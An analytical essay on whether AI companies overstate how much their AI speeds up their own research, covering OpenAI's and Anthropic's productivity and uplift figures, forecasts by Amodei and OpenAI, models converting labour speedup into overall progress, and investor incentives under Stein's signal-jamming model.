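# AI companies' incentives to overstate how fast their AI is advancing

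## What AI companies claim about their own acceleration

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also use them to do AI research, and some have begun to publish figures on how much this speeds up the work. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has released the most figures. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published two detailed reports in the autumn of 2026. The figures matter to people outside the companies because AI that speeds up AI development could bring dangerous systems before governments are ready for them, and almost nobody outside can observe the process directly. The companies are also raising very large sums of money and competing for a small pool of researchers, and a large figure may help with both. It is hard to tell whether this leads them to overstate how fast their AI is advancing, partly because it is often unclear exactly what they are claiming.

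If a company said "our researchers are four times as productive", a reader couldn't tell whether that meant lines of code, experiments, finished tasks or useful discoveries, which need not increase at the same rate. OpenAI's published figures show how widely such measures can differ. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the median active user in its research department generated 56 times as many tokens (fragments of words) with the company's AI tools in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks largely by themselves, were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. Both multipliers are presumably accurate, but neither measures how fast OpenAI's models are improving.

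The baseline is also missing. The invented company might mean four times as productive as in 2023, or four times as productive as the same people would be today without their AI tools. Only the second comparison isolates AI's contribution, because the first includes everything else that changed since 2023. For example, OpenAI found that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, and that the rise tracked the adoption of Codex, its coding agent. It also said that its available computing power had grown significantly since 2025. Researchers would presumably have run more experiments with the extra computing power even without agents, so some unknown part of the increase didn't come from agents.

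Then there is the matter of who "our researchers" are. OpenAI applies the word "researcher" to any member of its research organisation, including some people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Usage within that group is very uneven: in mid-August the median person used a little over $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, while the person at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A productivity figure drawn from the heavy users could be accurate and still tell a reader very little about the typical employee. (The usual word for the factor by which AI tools raise a person's or a team's output is *uplift*, and even careful writers use it for several quantities that can differ a great deal.)

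### How AI might speed up AI research

OpenAI describes the research process roughly as a series of steps in which someone designs an improvement to a model, writes tests to judge whether it works, builds the software to try it at scale, watches the training run for bugs and misbehaviour, and merges the winning ideas into a main training run. A failure at any step can delay the whole process. AI agents can now take over parts of several steps, most obviously writing code, monitoring runs and fixing broken infrastructure. Attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours that several OpenAI teams ran for researchers with technical problems, and one team has dropped the sessions to work on other improvements.

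If AI helps researchers build a better model, and that model gives better help, the result is a feedback loop. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement (RSI), and in its full form the AI systems would run the loop with little human involvement. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described the mechanism in much these terms. He has also pointed out that AI cannot speed up every part of the loop, since chips still have to be manufactured and training a model takes time. The speedup is further limited because, as agents take over the easy tasks, researchers spend more of their day on tasks that are hard to automate. If coding were half of the work and AI made it ten times faster, the work as a whole would go only about 1.8 times faster.

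It helps to reserve the word *acceleration* for an increase in the rate at which a company's AI improves, compared with a stated earlier period. AI can make a company's programmers much more productive without causing much acceleration. OpenAI acknowledges this about its own statistics, writing that the overall pace of progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics."

### Where the claims appear, and who hears them

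AI companies make some of these claims in blog posts and executive interviews. They make more formal ones in system cards, which describe a new model's tests, and in risk reports, which present the developer's argument about how dangerous its models are. A company that plans to sell shares to the public must also file a registration document, the S-1, with the US securities regulator, and a misleading statement in it can have legal consequences.

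Two outside organisations, METR and Epoch AI, do much of the checking of companies' claims. METR is a non-profit that measures AI capabilities and reviews developers' claims about risk. Epoch AI is a research group that, among other things, combines many AI benchmarks into one score so that progress can be plotted as a single line. It also published the classification of AI research work that OpenAI used to sort what its agents do.

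The claims reach investors, possible recruits, customers and regulators, often all at once. OpenAI published the 3.1 figure, for example, on 6 September 2026 in *Research acceleration*, a report addressed to the public, which argued that companies should have to track their progress toward RSI openly. When OpenAI staff shared the report on the forum LessWrong, one reader doubted that it had an audience, finding it too obvious for experts and too hard for everyone else. Two days after publication, Sarah Friar, who runs OpenAI's finances, cited the same figure in *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), an essay about OpenAI's business, between the size of its customer base and the falling cost of serving customers. She kept the word "effort" and noted that people still set the priorities, but she left out the report's warning about the overall pace of progress and cited the increase in experiments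 without the growth in computing power.

Claims about acceleration also reach potential recruits. In July 2026, The Information reported from a conference where young AI PhDs were queuing at OpenAI's booth to meet its researchers and recruiters. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at the company, told the publication that for most tasks he would choose GPT-5.6, then its latest announced model, over a human research intern. To a potential recruit, this suggested both that OpenAI was close to something important and that it would not need many interns.

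AI companies' incentives are less one-sided when they deal with regulators. Claiming a large speedup may persuade a government that the technology matters, but it may also invite rules. Some developers' safety policies also impose extra duties once AI speeds up their research past a set point. A company can therefore have reasons to want a large speedup figure in one document and a small one in another.

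### What counts as overstatement

Here, a company's claim about its own acceleration counts as an overstatement if it leads a reasonable reader to believe in more acceleration than the evidence supports, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. The definition leaves out intent because outsiders can sometimes compare a claim with the evidence behind it, but can rarely show what an executive privately believed. A literally true claim can also be an overstatement, because the definition depends on what a reasonable reader would conclude.

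The crudest way to overstate progress is to publish a false figure, whether miscounted or made up. There is little public evidence that OpenAI has done this. Even Gear Live's sharply critical *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) concedes that the company's metrics are probably accurate. It also objects, fairly, that nobody outside OpenAI can check them.

On the evidence so far, a more common failure is to use a true figure as a measure of the wrong quantity. Kahn (2026) began the Fortune article *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* by writing that OpenAI's agents produce "more than three days of research output" for each day its human researchers work. OpenAI had written "effort". An agent that spends eight hours on an approach that fails has contributed a workday of effort and possibly no output. The error was Kahn's, and the correct wording is quoted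 further down in the article, but it shows how easily a reader can mistake an input for a result. Anthropic's statement that its engineers merge eight times as much code as before could lead readers to make a similar mistake, and METR (2026) objects that code production is "difficult to map to productivity in R&D."

Such substitutions do not always make the company look better. In November OpenAI estimated that its agents succeed without human intervention at 25% of tasks that involve writing code for running and serving models. The summary of *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) says the agents "fail 75%" of such tasks. That doesn't follow, because an agent that succeeds after a researcher steps in has not failed. The article also errs in the other direction by presenting OpenAI's valuation of agent use at list prices as compute bills that researchers "rack up", although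 OpenAI does not pay its own list prices.

Selective disclosure is harder to spot, because every published number may be accurate and properly labelled. The 79% in Udinmwen's headline is the estimated rate at which agents succeed, unaided, at monitoring training runs for problems. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives it next to the 25%, as OpenAI did. If the company had released only the 79%, nobody outside could have called it false, but readers would have thought the agents much more capable. Friar's use of the 3.1 figure is a mild real example. The caveats had been published two days earlier, but in a document that most readers of a business essay would not open.

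Finally, a company may be wrong and believe what it says. Staff who use fast-improving tools all day may overestimate how much research is speeding up. In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay on the prospect of recursive self-improvement (RSI), which some observers suspected was marketing. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who found in the essay "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". That mix seems a sensible default assumption. Investors who rely on a sincere but mistaken estimate can still lose money.

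These claims differ from what people usually call *AI washing*, which is selling a product as AI when it contains little or none. Nobody doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI have real AI systems, or that their staff use them heavily. The dispute is over how much those systems speed up the companies' own work, and a company can get that badly wrong even if its product is excellent.

### Forecasts: Davos, January 2026

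The definition of overstatement is harder to apply to forecasts, because there is no present quantity to check them against. The fairest approach is to compare how confident a forecast would have made a reasonable listener with how much confidence the evidence supported at the time. By this test, a forecast that fails was not necessarily an overstatement, and a forecast may have been an overstatement even if it came true by luck.

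At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Amodei shared a stage with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to the Forum's machine-generated transcript, Amodei began his forecast with "I think, I don't know", then said that "we might be six to 12 months away" from a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end". News coverage tends to reduce this to the claim that AI would do software engineers' jobs within a year. As evidence, Amodei mentioned engineers at Anthropic who had told him that they no longer write any code and only edit what the model writes, but he did not say how many. He stressed that he was very uncertain how fast the rest of the loop would close, though he found it hard to see it taking more than a few years.

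Hassabis was far more cautious. He stood by an earlier estimate of a 50% chance, by the end of the decade, of a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have. He agreed that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because one can verify the output. His doubts concerned natural science, where testing a prediction may require a slow physical experiment, and the ability to come up with a good question in the first place. For that, he thought "one or two missing ingredients" might remain. He said it was unknown whether the loop would fully close. The two men disagreed about how much would follow once AI could do software engineering, and Amodei said their difference came down to how fast the loop closes on coding.

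Amodei had a financial incentive to forecast faster progress than Hassabis did, but the transcript doesn't show whether it influenced his forecast. Anthropic was raising a new round of funding, as the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, pointed out on stage, while Hassabis has Google behind him. Amodei replied that more capable models bring in more revenue, and that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year, to about $10 billion in 2025, an argument that would have appealed to investors. But Hassabis also gave technical reasons for his slower timeline, which don't depend on his funding, and Amodei said he would prefer that timeline to his own and wished there were five to ten years to prepare.

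By early December 2026 the twelve months had not quite run out. If the forecast was about who writes the code, it held up well: by May, Anthropic reported, Claude was the author or co-author of 80% of the company's code. "End to end" is a stiffer test. The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published on 18 November. EconoTimes gives the main results:

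| Estimated time the task would take a person | Completed without human intervention, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's researchers gave these tasks to OpenAI's own agents, so the results bear only indirectly on Amodei's forecast, and the company cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. A doubling or more in seven months is very fast, but more than half of the tasks in each row still ended without an unaided success. Amodei's "most" is defensible as a description of the coding, but no public evidence showed that "maybe all" had come true for the job end to end. When he made the forecast in January, he hedged it and offered a few conversations with colleagues as evidence. It was a borderline overstatement for someone who heard the whole answer and a clear one for someone who read only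 the short version.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set a date for its forecast and has since declared the forecast fulfilled. In a livestream on 28 October 2025, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the company was planning for "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by September 2026, using a significant amount of computing power, and for a "meaningful, fully automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (OpenAI, 2025). He warned that the dates might be quite wrong. Chief executive Sam Altman then called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" by September, and said of the company's goals that it had "missed them miserably before". The next day, in a post preserved in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), Altman described an internal goal of an automated research intern "running on hundreds of thousands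 of GPUs" (the chips that run AI models) and wrote, "We may totally fail at this goal".

OpenAI hedged the target heavily and did not define it. Others supplied their own descriptions and dropped some of the hedges. By March 2026, S5 Labs' *OpenAI's Path to Autonomous AI Researchers* (2026) described an "autonomous" intern that would tackle research problems "independently", although on the livestream Pachocki had used "autonomously" only for the system due in 2028. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman without the "sort of".

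On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, "according to our measurements", it had reached the goal. This time it gave a definition, saying that an intern "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live complained that OpenAI had set the target, defined it, measured it and then marked its own work. The complaint has force mainly because OpenAI published the definition together with the result, and a company is much less likely to fail a test it writes afterwards than one it writes eleven months in advance.

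OpenAI quite possibly had its intern by the September definition. The word "can" means only that the system manages such tasks some of the time, and an intern may need a good deal of supervision. The supervision was considerable, with more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months needing at least one human intervention. The text of the announcement gives no success rate for tasks of several days, which the definition expressly includes.

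Pachocki's 2025 version of the goal was instead that the interns would "meaningfully accelerate our researchers". That is a claim about acceleration, or at least uplift, and the evidence for it is weaker. OpenAI cited rising use of agents, faster coding and more experiments, which it described as "consistent with the broader impression many of us have internally" that the tools are speeding up research. That impression may well be right, but a reader who took the September announcement as proof that OpenAI had fully met the 2025 goal would be relying on the staff's own sense of their speed. For the automated researcher due in March 2028, OpenAI reported "strong progress" and again offered no test that an outsider could apply.

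## What "twice as fast" can mean

In an April 2026 system card, Anthropic described the effect of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it used internally but did not release to the public. Technical staff said in an internal survey that the model made them around four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic estimated that its overall AI progress had sped up by a factor of less than two, and that reaching two would take a productivity uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe." Ten times four is forty, so at first sight this seems to mean that Anthropic's staff would have to become forty times as productive before its AI improved twice as fast.

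Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research was very sceptical of the 4x productivity figure, and complained that outsiders couldn't tell what it referred to. In Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he listed four things that "productivity uplift" might mean. Their values can differ severalfold for the same people in the same week.

### One team, five figures

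Suppose a team of ten AI researchers each work 40 hours a week, for a total of 400 hours. They spend 200 hours directing coding agents and checking their output, and the other 200 on work the agents can't speed up, such as choosing experiments, interpreting results and sitting in meetings. The agents write 95% of the code. Writing the week's code by hand would have taken 1,400 hours, but the project only needed the part that would have taken 600. The rest was dashboards, spare charts and a rewrite of something that already worked. Nobody would have bothered with these before the agents arrived, so this example counts them as worth nothing to keep the sums simple.

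| Notion | Question | This team |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work done by AI | How much of the code (or of some other measure of work) came from AI? | 95% |
| Current-work acceleration | How many times longer would last week's tasks have taken without AI? | 4 |
| Parallel labour acceleration | How many times as many staff, without AI, would be equally useful? | 3 |
| Serial labour acceleration | How many times faster would the same staff, without AI, have to work to be equally useful? | 2 |
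| Overall progress speedup | How many times faster would AI capabilities advance if the whole company were like this team? | 1.3 |

The figure of 4 comes from dividing the 1,600 hours the week's work would have taken without AI by the 400 hours it did take. But without AI, the team would have skipped the dashboards. The useful part of the work would have taken 800 hours by hand, so ten people working twice as fast at everything, including meetings, would have delivered the same value. Their serial labour acceleration is therefore 2.

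Twenty people at ordinary speed also have 800 hours a week, but they would probably get less done. Under Greenblatt's definition, the extra staff have the same skills and knowledge of the company as the existing ones, so training isn't the problem. But they still have to coordinate, and some steps can't start until others finish. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a robot factory. Its productivity won't double in ten minutes however many engineers join, because they have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds. The 3 in the table is based on a guess that the team would need thirty people to make up for such delays. Still, it is fairly safe to say that a company that reports the parallel figure will seem to gain more from AI than one that reports the serial figure, even when the facts are the same.

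The share of work is the hardest of the five to convert into anything else. This team is about twice as productive, not twenty times, even though people write only one line in twenty. In an earlier Redwood Research post, Greenblatt guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value.

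Companies may publish AI's share of the work because it is easier to count than the work's value. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the portion of AI research and development "performed by AI itself" among three things the company wants the public to be able to track. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August the hours worked by interactive AI agents outnumbered employees' hours by six to one. By that count AI did six sevenths of the work, but the ratio, like OpenAI's 3.1 workdays, measures effort rather than results. They also found that human attention had become the bottleneck, and that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

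### What people answer when asked

If you ask people how much AI speeds them up, many will probably give a number like the 4. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their *speed uplift*, meaning how much faster they completed the tasks they did, and separately about their *value uplift*, meaning how much more valuable their work was. The median answer was 3 for speed and, depending on the wording, between 1.4 and 2 for value. METR had expected speed uplift to be higher, because people take on extra tasks that AI makes easy. It guessed that respondents to Anthropic's surveys may be thinking of the tasks they now do with AI, which would make their answers estimates of current-work acceleration.

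Two of METR's questions also came close to separating the serial notion of speed from the parallel one. METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It also asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The robot-factory argument implies that the second question should produce larger answers, and METR expected it to, but the results did not clearly show this. The difference may be small in practice, but it seems at least as likely that people can't estimate either quantity well enough for it to show.

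Greenblatt prefers the serial notion, which fixes the dashboard problem but is still awkward to estimate. A reader commenting at Redwood Research called current-work acceleration and the share of work "relatively useless", because both ignore how AI changes what a company chooses to do. The same reader thought the serial and parallel versions were better but still not ideal. Very fast people without AI would write less code than ordinary people with agents, because writing code by hand would still take more work than having agents write it, and they would spend the time on something else. Estimating the serial figure therefore requires imagining a company that does a different mix of work and judging whether it would be better off.

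The figures for the imagined team all compare working with AI to working without it, but some measurements compare two AI models instead. In the pilot experiment in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. If Opus 4.6 made this task, say, 1.5 times faster than working without AI, Fable 5's speedup over no AI, the baseline Anthropic used for Mythos Preview, would be 2.7. Because everyone worked on the same task, nobody could inflate the result by building dashboards, but the result covers only one kind of research work.

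### From faster staff to faster progress

Greenblatt's model gets from serial labour acceleration to overall progress in two steps. The first concerns research. Researchers need computing power, or *compute*, to test their ideas. Greenblatt assumes that

research progress = (serial labour acceleration)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

with every quantity expressed as a multiple of its level without AI help. The exponents add up to one, so if staff worked four times as fast and also had four times the compute, research would go four times as fast. If only the staff speed up, they spend more of their time waiting for experiments, and research goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast.

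In the second step Greenblatt allows for the fact that research is only part of what makes AI better. Companies also train their models with more and more compute, and in this model that growth continues at its old pace however fast the researchers work. He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. The overall speedup is then ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, which he rounds to 1.75. The same sums run backwards give the requirement for a doubling. Research has to go 2.5 times as fast, since ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ = 2, and for that the staff have to work about 5.3 times as fast. (The imagined team's 2 becomes 1.3 by the same route.)

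Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents. He calls 0.3 and 0.7 for labour "somewhat plausible", and they change the answer a great deal:

| Exponent on labour | Research progress if staff work 4 times as fast | Overall progress | Labour acceleration needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 2.15 | 1.75 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

A true fourfold labour acceleration would already have more than doubled Anthropic's pace with the highest exponent and raised it by about a third with the lowest.

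Imagining a slower company can help estimate the exponent. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* compares an ordinary AI company with one that has a fifth as many staff, none of above-median ability, and a fiftieth of the time to work. Anyone who thinks the slow company would do nearly as well should also expect little from AI that speeds researchers up. A tenfold cut in working time is a milder case, within the range of changes for which Greenblatt trusts his formula (less than about thirtyfold). If a company's researchers worked four hours a week instead of forty, with all their computers still available, an exponent of 0.3 implies that they would make half as much research progress as before. An exponent of 0.55 implies a bit over a quarter as much, and 0.7 implies a fifth. Half seems too high, which counts against an exponent of 0.3, although slowing researchers down could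 well hurt more than speeding them up helps.

The two-thirds share is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that estimates of software progress rest on limited data and dubious statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of these assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. It also says that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. If only half of AI progress came from research, research would have to go three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast, and the labour acceleration required would rise from 5.3 to about 7.4.

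### Anthropic's factor of ten

If the 4 in Anthropic's survey was a serial labour acceleration, the company was claiming that doubling the pace of progress would require an acceleration of about 40, roughly eight times Greenblatt's figure. At 40, every employee would do forty weeks of work each week, which Greenblatt thought "would yield much more than 2x faster progress". His formula would put overall progress at more than five times its old pace, though 40 is outside the range where he trusts it. By his understanding, a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require an acceleration of about 8 for a doubling.

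Greenblatt's model gives a requirement close to 40 only under pessimistic assumptions about labour. If the exponent is 0.3 and only half of AI progress comes from research, the requirement is 39. Alternatively, compute might be a tighter bottleneck than the formula allows, so that each further gain in researchers' speed helps less than the last. Anthropic gave a reason of this kind, writing that "promising ideas need to be de-risked at scale". It said it had combined the survey result with its best estimates of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, but it did not give those estimates in the card. Greenblatt asked it to publish the modelling or let a third party review it.

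He also saw that both sides could be right if the 4 was never a serial labour acceleration. If the survey mostly captured a general impression, or current-work acceleration, staff would be answering 40 by the time the true serial figure reached about 5. Suppose that in a year or two the imagined team's weekly output would take 16,000 hours by hand, with only about 2,100 of those hours going into useful work. Its current-work acceleration would then be 40 and its serial labour acceleration 5.3. For the two figures to differ this much, low-value work would have to grow much faster than useful work, which is plausible when agents make it nearly effortless. Kwa (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa of METR, gives examples of such work at METR, including a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check.

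This reading fits Greenblatt's own guess, which he held with low confidence, that Mythos Preview gave Anthropic a serial labour acceleration of about 1.55. He thought that well-informed employees would also put it closer to 1.5 than to 4. In his model 1.55 makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, where a true 4 would make it 1.75 times as fast, so a reader who took the survey figure at face value would have believed in roughly four times as much extra speed as Greenblatt did. Anthropic did warn in the same passage that uplift on tasks "does not translate one-for-one" into research progress. It also disclosed that when it followed up early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself, each contribution turned out to be real but smaller or different in kind than people had first thought. Someone who read the whole passage would probably not have come away with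 an exaggerated idea of the company's acceleration. The factor of ten, if anything, pushes the reader the other way, by making a doubling look remote. (A doubling is also, roughly, the level at which Anthropic's safety policy imposes further duties.)

### Later estimates of what a doubling takes

In the July note, Kwa used Greenblatt's exponents and put the requirement at about 3.5. This is lower than 5.3 because Kwa asked when research would go twice as fast, and left out the third of progress that Greenblatt attributes to larger training runs. Kwa had estimated from the amount of code Anthropic's staff merge that they were probably more than twice as productive. Kwa thought this was compatible with the company's "below 2×" because the two figures probably measured different things.

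The newest public conversion is in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), by Ajeya Cotra, who also works at METR. She reasons that to double overall progress, research would have to go about two to three times as fast. She treats labour and experiment compute as similarly important, which amounts to an exponent of about a half, so the labour acceleration has to be the square of the research speedup, or between 4 and 9. She adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, an effect Greenblatt had deliberately set aside, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of fast progress, she thinks the required labour acceleration might be around 10, though she stresses that it could be substantially more or less. This is a serial speedup, as if every researcher lived through ten days for each day outside, and she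 thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

Cotra was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably most of the reason, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12, but Anthropic had claimed in April that a doubling would require survey answers near 40. This suggests that Anthropic set the requirement too high, perhaps by a factor of three or so, though the comparison is loose because nobody has shown that the two figures measure the same thing.

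The 12 could still be inflated. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to buy them proportionally more experiment compute, since otherwise they can't test their extra ideas. After allowing for this, Tadepalli cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. Under Greenblatt's formula, if experiment compute grew in step with the researchers' speed, a labour figure of 2.5 would be enough to double overall progress, because research would also go 2.5 times as fast.

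## Why investors' enthusiasm rewards large claims

Investors in an AI company are paying mostly for profit it hasn't made yet. If AI is speeding up AI research, that profit could come sooner and be much larger, so a claim that this is happening can raise the share price even if nothing else about the company has changed.

Suppose investors expect a company to be worth $1 trillion if its AI keeps improving at the old pace, and $10 trillion if AI takes over most of the work of improving AI. They give the second outcome a 5% chance. Leaving aside risk and delay, they should pay 0.95 × $1 trillion + 0.05 × $10 trillion, or $1.45 trillion, for the whole company. The company then publishes an impressive speedup figure, and investors raise the chance from 5% to 6%. The price rises by the change in probability times the gap between the two values:

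0.01 × ($10 trillion − $1 trillion) = $90 billion

These investors still think it 94% likely that the larger outcome won't happen, so a claim can be worth a lot of money without convincing anyone that it is true. Most of the $90 billion goes to the existing shareholders, who usually include the founders and staff. The company itself benefits when it sells new shares. If it sells 5% of itself, it collects about $4.5 billion more than it would have before the claim.

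The result depends heavily on the larger value. If that were $3 trillion, the same percentage point would add only $20 billion. The example also assumes that the company would keep the gains from faster progress. Garfinkle (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom* that AI risks becoming a commodity. If every company's research sped up together, competition might pass most of the benefit to customers. A claim could even lower the price if it led investors to expect strict regulation.

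### What Anthropic has at stake

Anthropic is the best-documented case because of its S-1. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft, soon after raising $65 billion at a valuation of about $965 billion. It made the document public on 26 October, when people expected it to be worth $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion on listing (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). It priced its shares at $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, compared with the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

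At that valuation, the invented percentage point above would be worth about as much as Anthropic raised in the largest share offering on record.

The business behind the valuation is large and growing very fast, though less fast than it was:

| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7bn | 132% | −$1.7bn |
| Second quarter | $11.6bn | 144% | +$1.0bn |
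| Third quarter | $17.0bn | 47% | −$0.6bn |

The third-quarter results come from an amendment to the S-1 that Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, describes in detail. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing power it had rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and on $2 billion of charges for a donation scheme. (The headline net loss of $104 billion over nine months, which Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes from CNBC, is mostly an accounting effect. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and they became a bigger liability as the company became more valuable.)

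Anthropic had also promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. At the third quarter's pace, it would need about 13 years of revenue to cover that, even if it paid for nothing else. Tully counted $630 billion of compute deals in the October filing and found that Anthropic must pay for 70% of them by value whether or not it uses the capacity. A company with commitments like these needs investors to believe that demand will keep growing for a long time.

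Anthropic also needs investors to believe in its research. Mowshowitz (2026), in a close reading titled *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI. By this reading, Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Failure would then mean both missing the gains from success and losing business to rivals. An investor who accepted the plan would have good reason to study every figure on research speed.

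Some business figures could be mistaken for evidence of faster research. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) lists revenue per employee among the highlights of Anthropic's S-1. It rose nearly fivefold, from $1.4 million in September 2025 to more than $6.6 million a year later. Revenue per employee can grow this much because customers buy more, without research getting any faster, so the increase doesn't confirm the staff's impression that they were four times as productive.

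### Stein's model

Companies can have a reason to exaggerate even when investors expect it and discount what they are told. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed this for company profits, in response to an argument economists often made in the 1980s that such discounting should make exaggeration pointless.

In Stein's model, managers can raise this year's profit by borrowing from next year's, for example by skimping on customer service that would have won loyal customers. Investors can't see how much managers borrow, so they forecast future profits from total profit, which is partly lasting and partly luck. Managers care about the long run but also about today's share price, perhaps because they will sell some of their shares or the company needs to issue new ones. They therefore borrow from future profit to raise the share price, which economists call *signal-jamming*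 because it interferes with the signal investors rely on.

Managers keep borrowing until the last dollar costs them as much as it gains. If *b* is the amount borrowed, *c′(b)* is what the last borrowed dollar costs next year, *r* is the discount rate, π is the fraction of their shares that managers sell at today's price, and α is the weight investors put on the latest profits in their forecasts, then

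c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

When π is zero, managers don't care about today's price, the right-hand side is 1 + r, and they borrow nothing. If the discount rate is 10%, managers sell a tenth of their shares, and investors put a weight of one half on the latest profits, the right-hand side becomes 1.83. Managers will then give up as much as $1.83 next year to show one more dollar today, though they should give up no more than $1.10.

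A simpler version of the idea applies to speedup claims. Suppose a company's price rises by *k* for each unit of speedup it reports, and inflating the report by *b* costs the company *c·b²/2*, so that each further bit of exaggeration costs more than the last. The company's net gain from inflating, *k·b − c·b²/2*, is largest when *b = k/c*. With *k* = 0.6 and *c* = 2, the company inflates by 0.3 and reports a true speedup of 2.0 as 2.3.

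Investors can do the same calculation, so they subtract 0.3 and arrive at 2.0. The exaggeration fools nobody and costs the company 0.09. If the company reported the true 2.0, however, investors would still subtract 0.3 and read it as 1.7. The company would save the 0.09 but lose 0.18 on its price. Each company is therefore better off exaggerating, although all of them would do better if they could commit to telling the truth. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people acting in their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

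### Does the model fit AI companies?

The first assumption is that the people in charge care about today's share price. Stein attributes this partly to the threat of a takeover, which Anthropic's founders have little reason to fear. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. Insiders also did not rush to sell in the offering, where existing holders planned to sell fewer than 24 million of the 825 million shares. Most of the pressure on Anthropic probably comes from its need for new money. Stein treats this need as equivalent to a takeover threat, because a company that must issue shares cares about the price it gets for them.

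Stein's model also requires the exaggeration to be hard to see, and AI companies meet that condition better than most of the companies he had in mind. He pointed out that managers are least likely to distort what accountants can easily measure, such as spending on factories. The speed of research is harder to check than revenue, as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic illustrate.

Stein expected less signal-jamming at start-ups. If a company's future depends on a product it hasn't developed yet, investors learn little from this year's profit, so the company has little reason to inflate it. But this applies only to profits. Investors who can't learn much from profits will look for something else to forecast with, and the pace of the company's research is an obvious candidate. Few companies' prospects change as quickly as those of AI companies. In Stein's model, investors also put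 more weight on the latest figure when prospects change quickly, because older figures go out of date.

Stein's model fits AI companies worst on the cost of exaggerating. Stein's managers lose real money because they give up good investments, while an AI company can choose a flattering survey question for free. If *c* were 0.5 instead of 2, the company would inflate by 1.2, and a true 2.0 would be reported as 3.2. However, a false statement in an S-1 can lead to lawsuits, and a failed forecast makes an executive less credible the next time. A company might also spend real money to inflate its numbers, by having agents do a lot of low-value work that raises usage counts, which would be close to Stein's original case.

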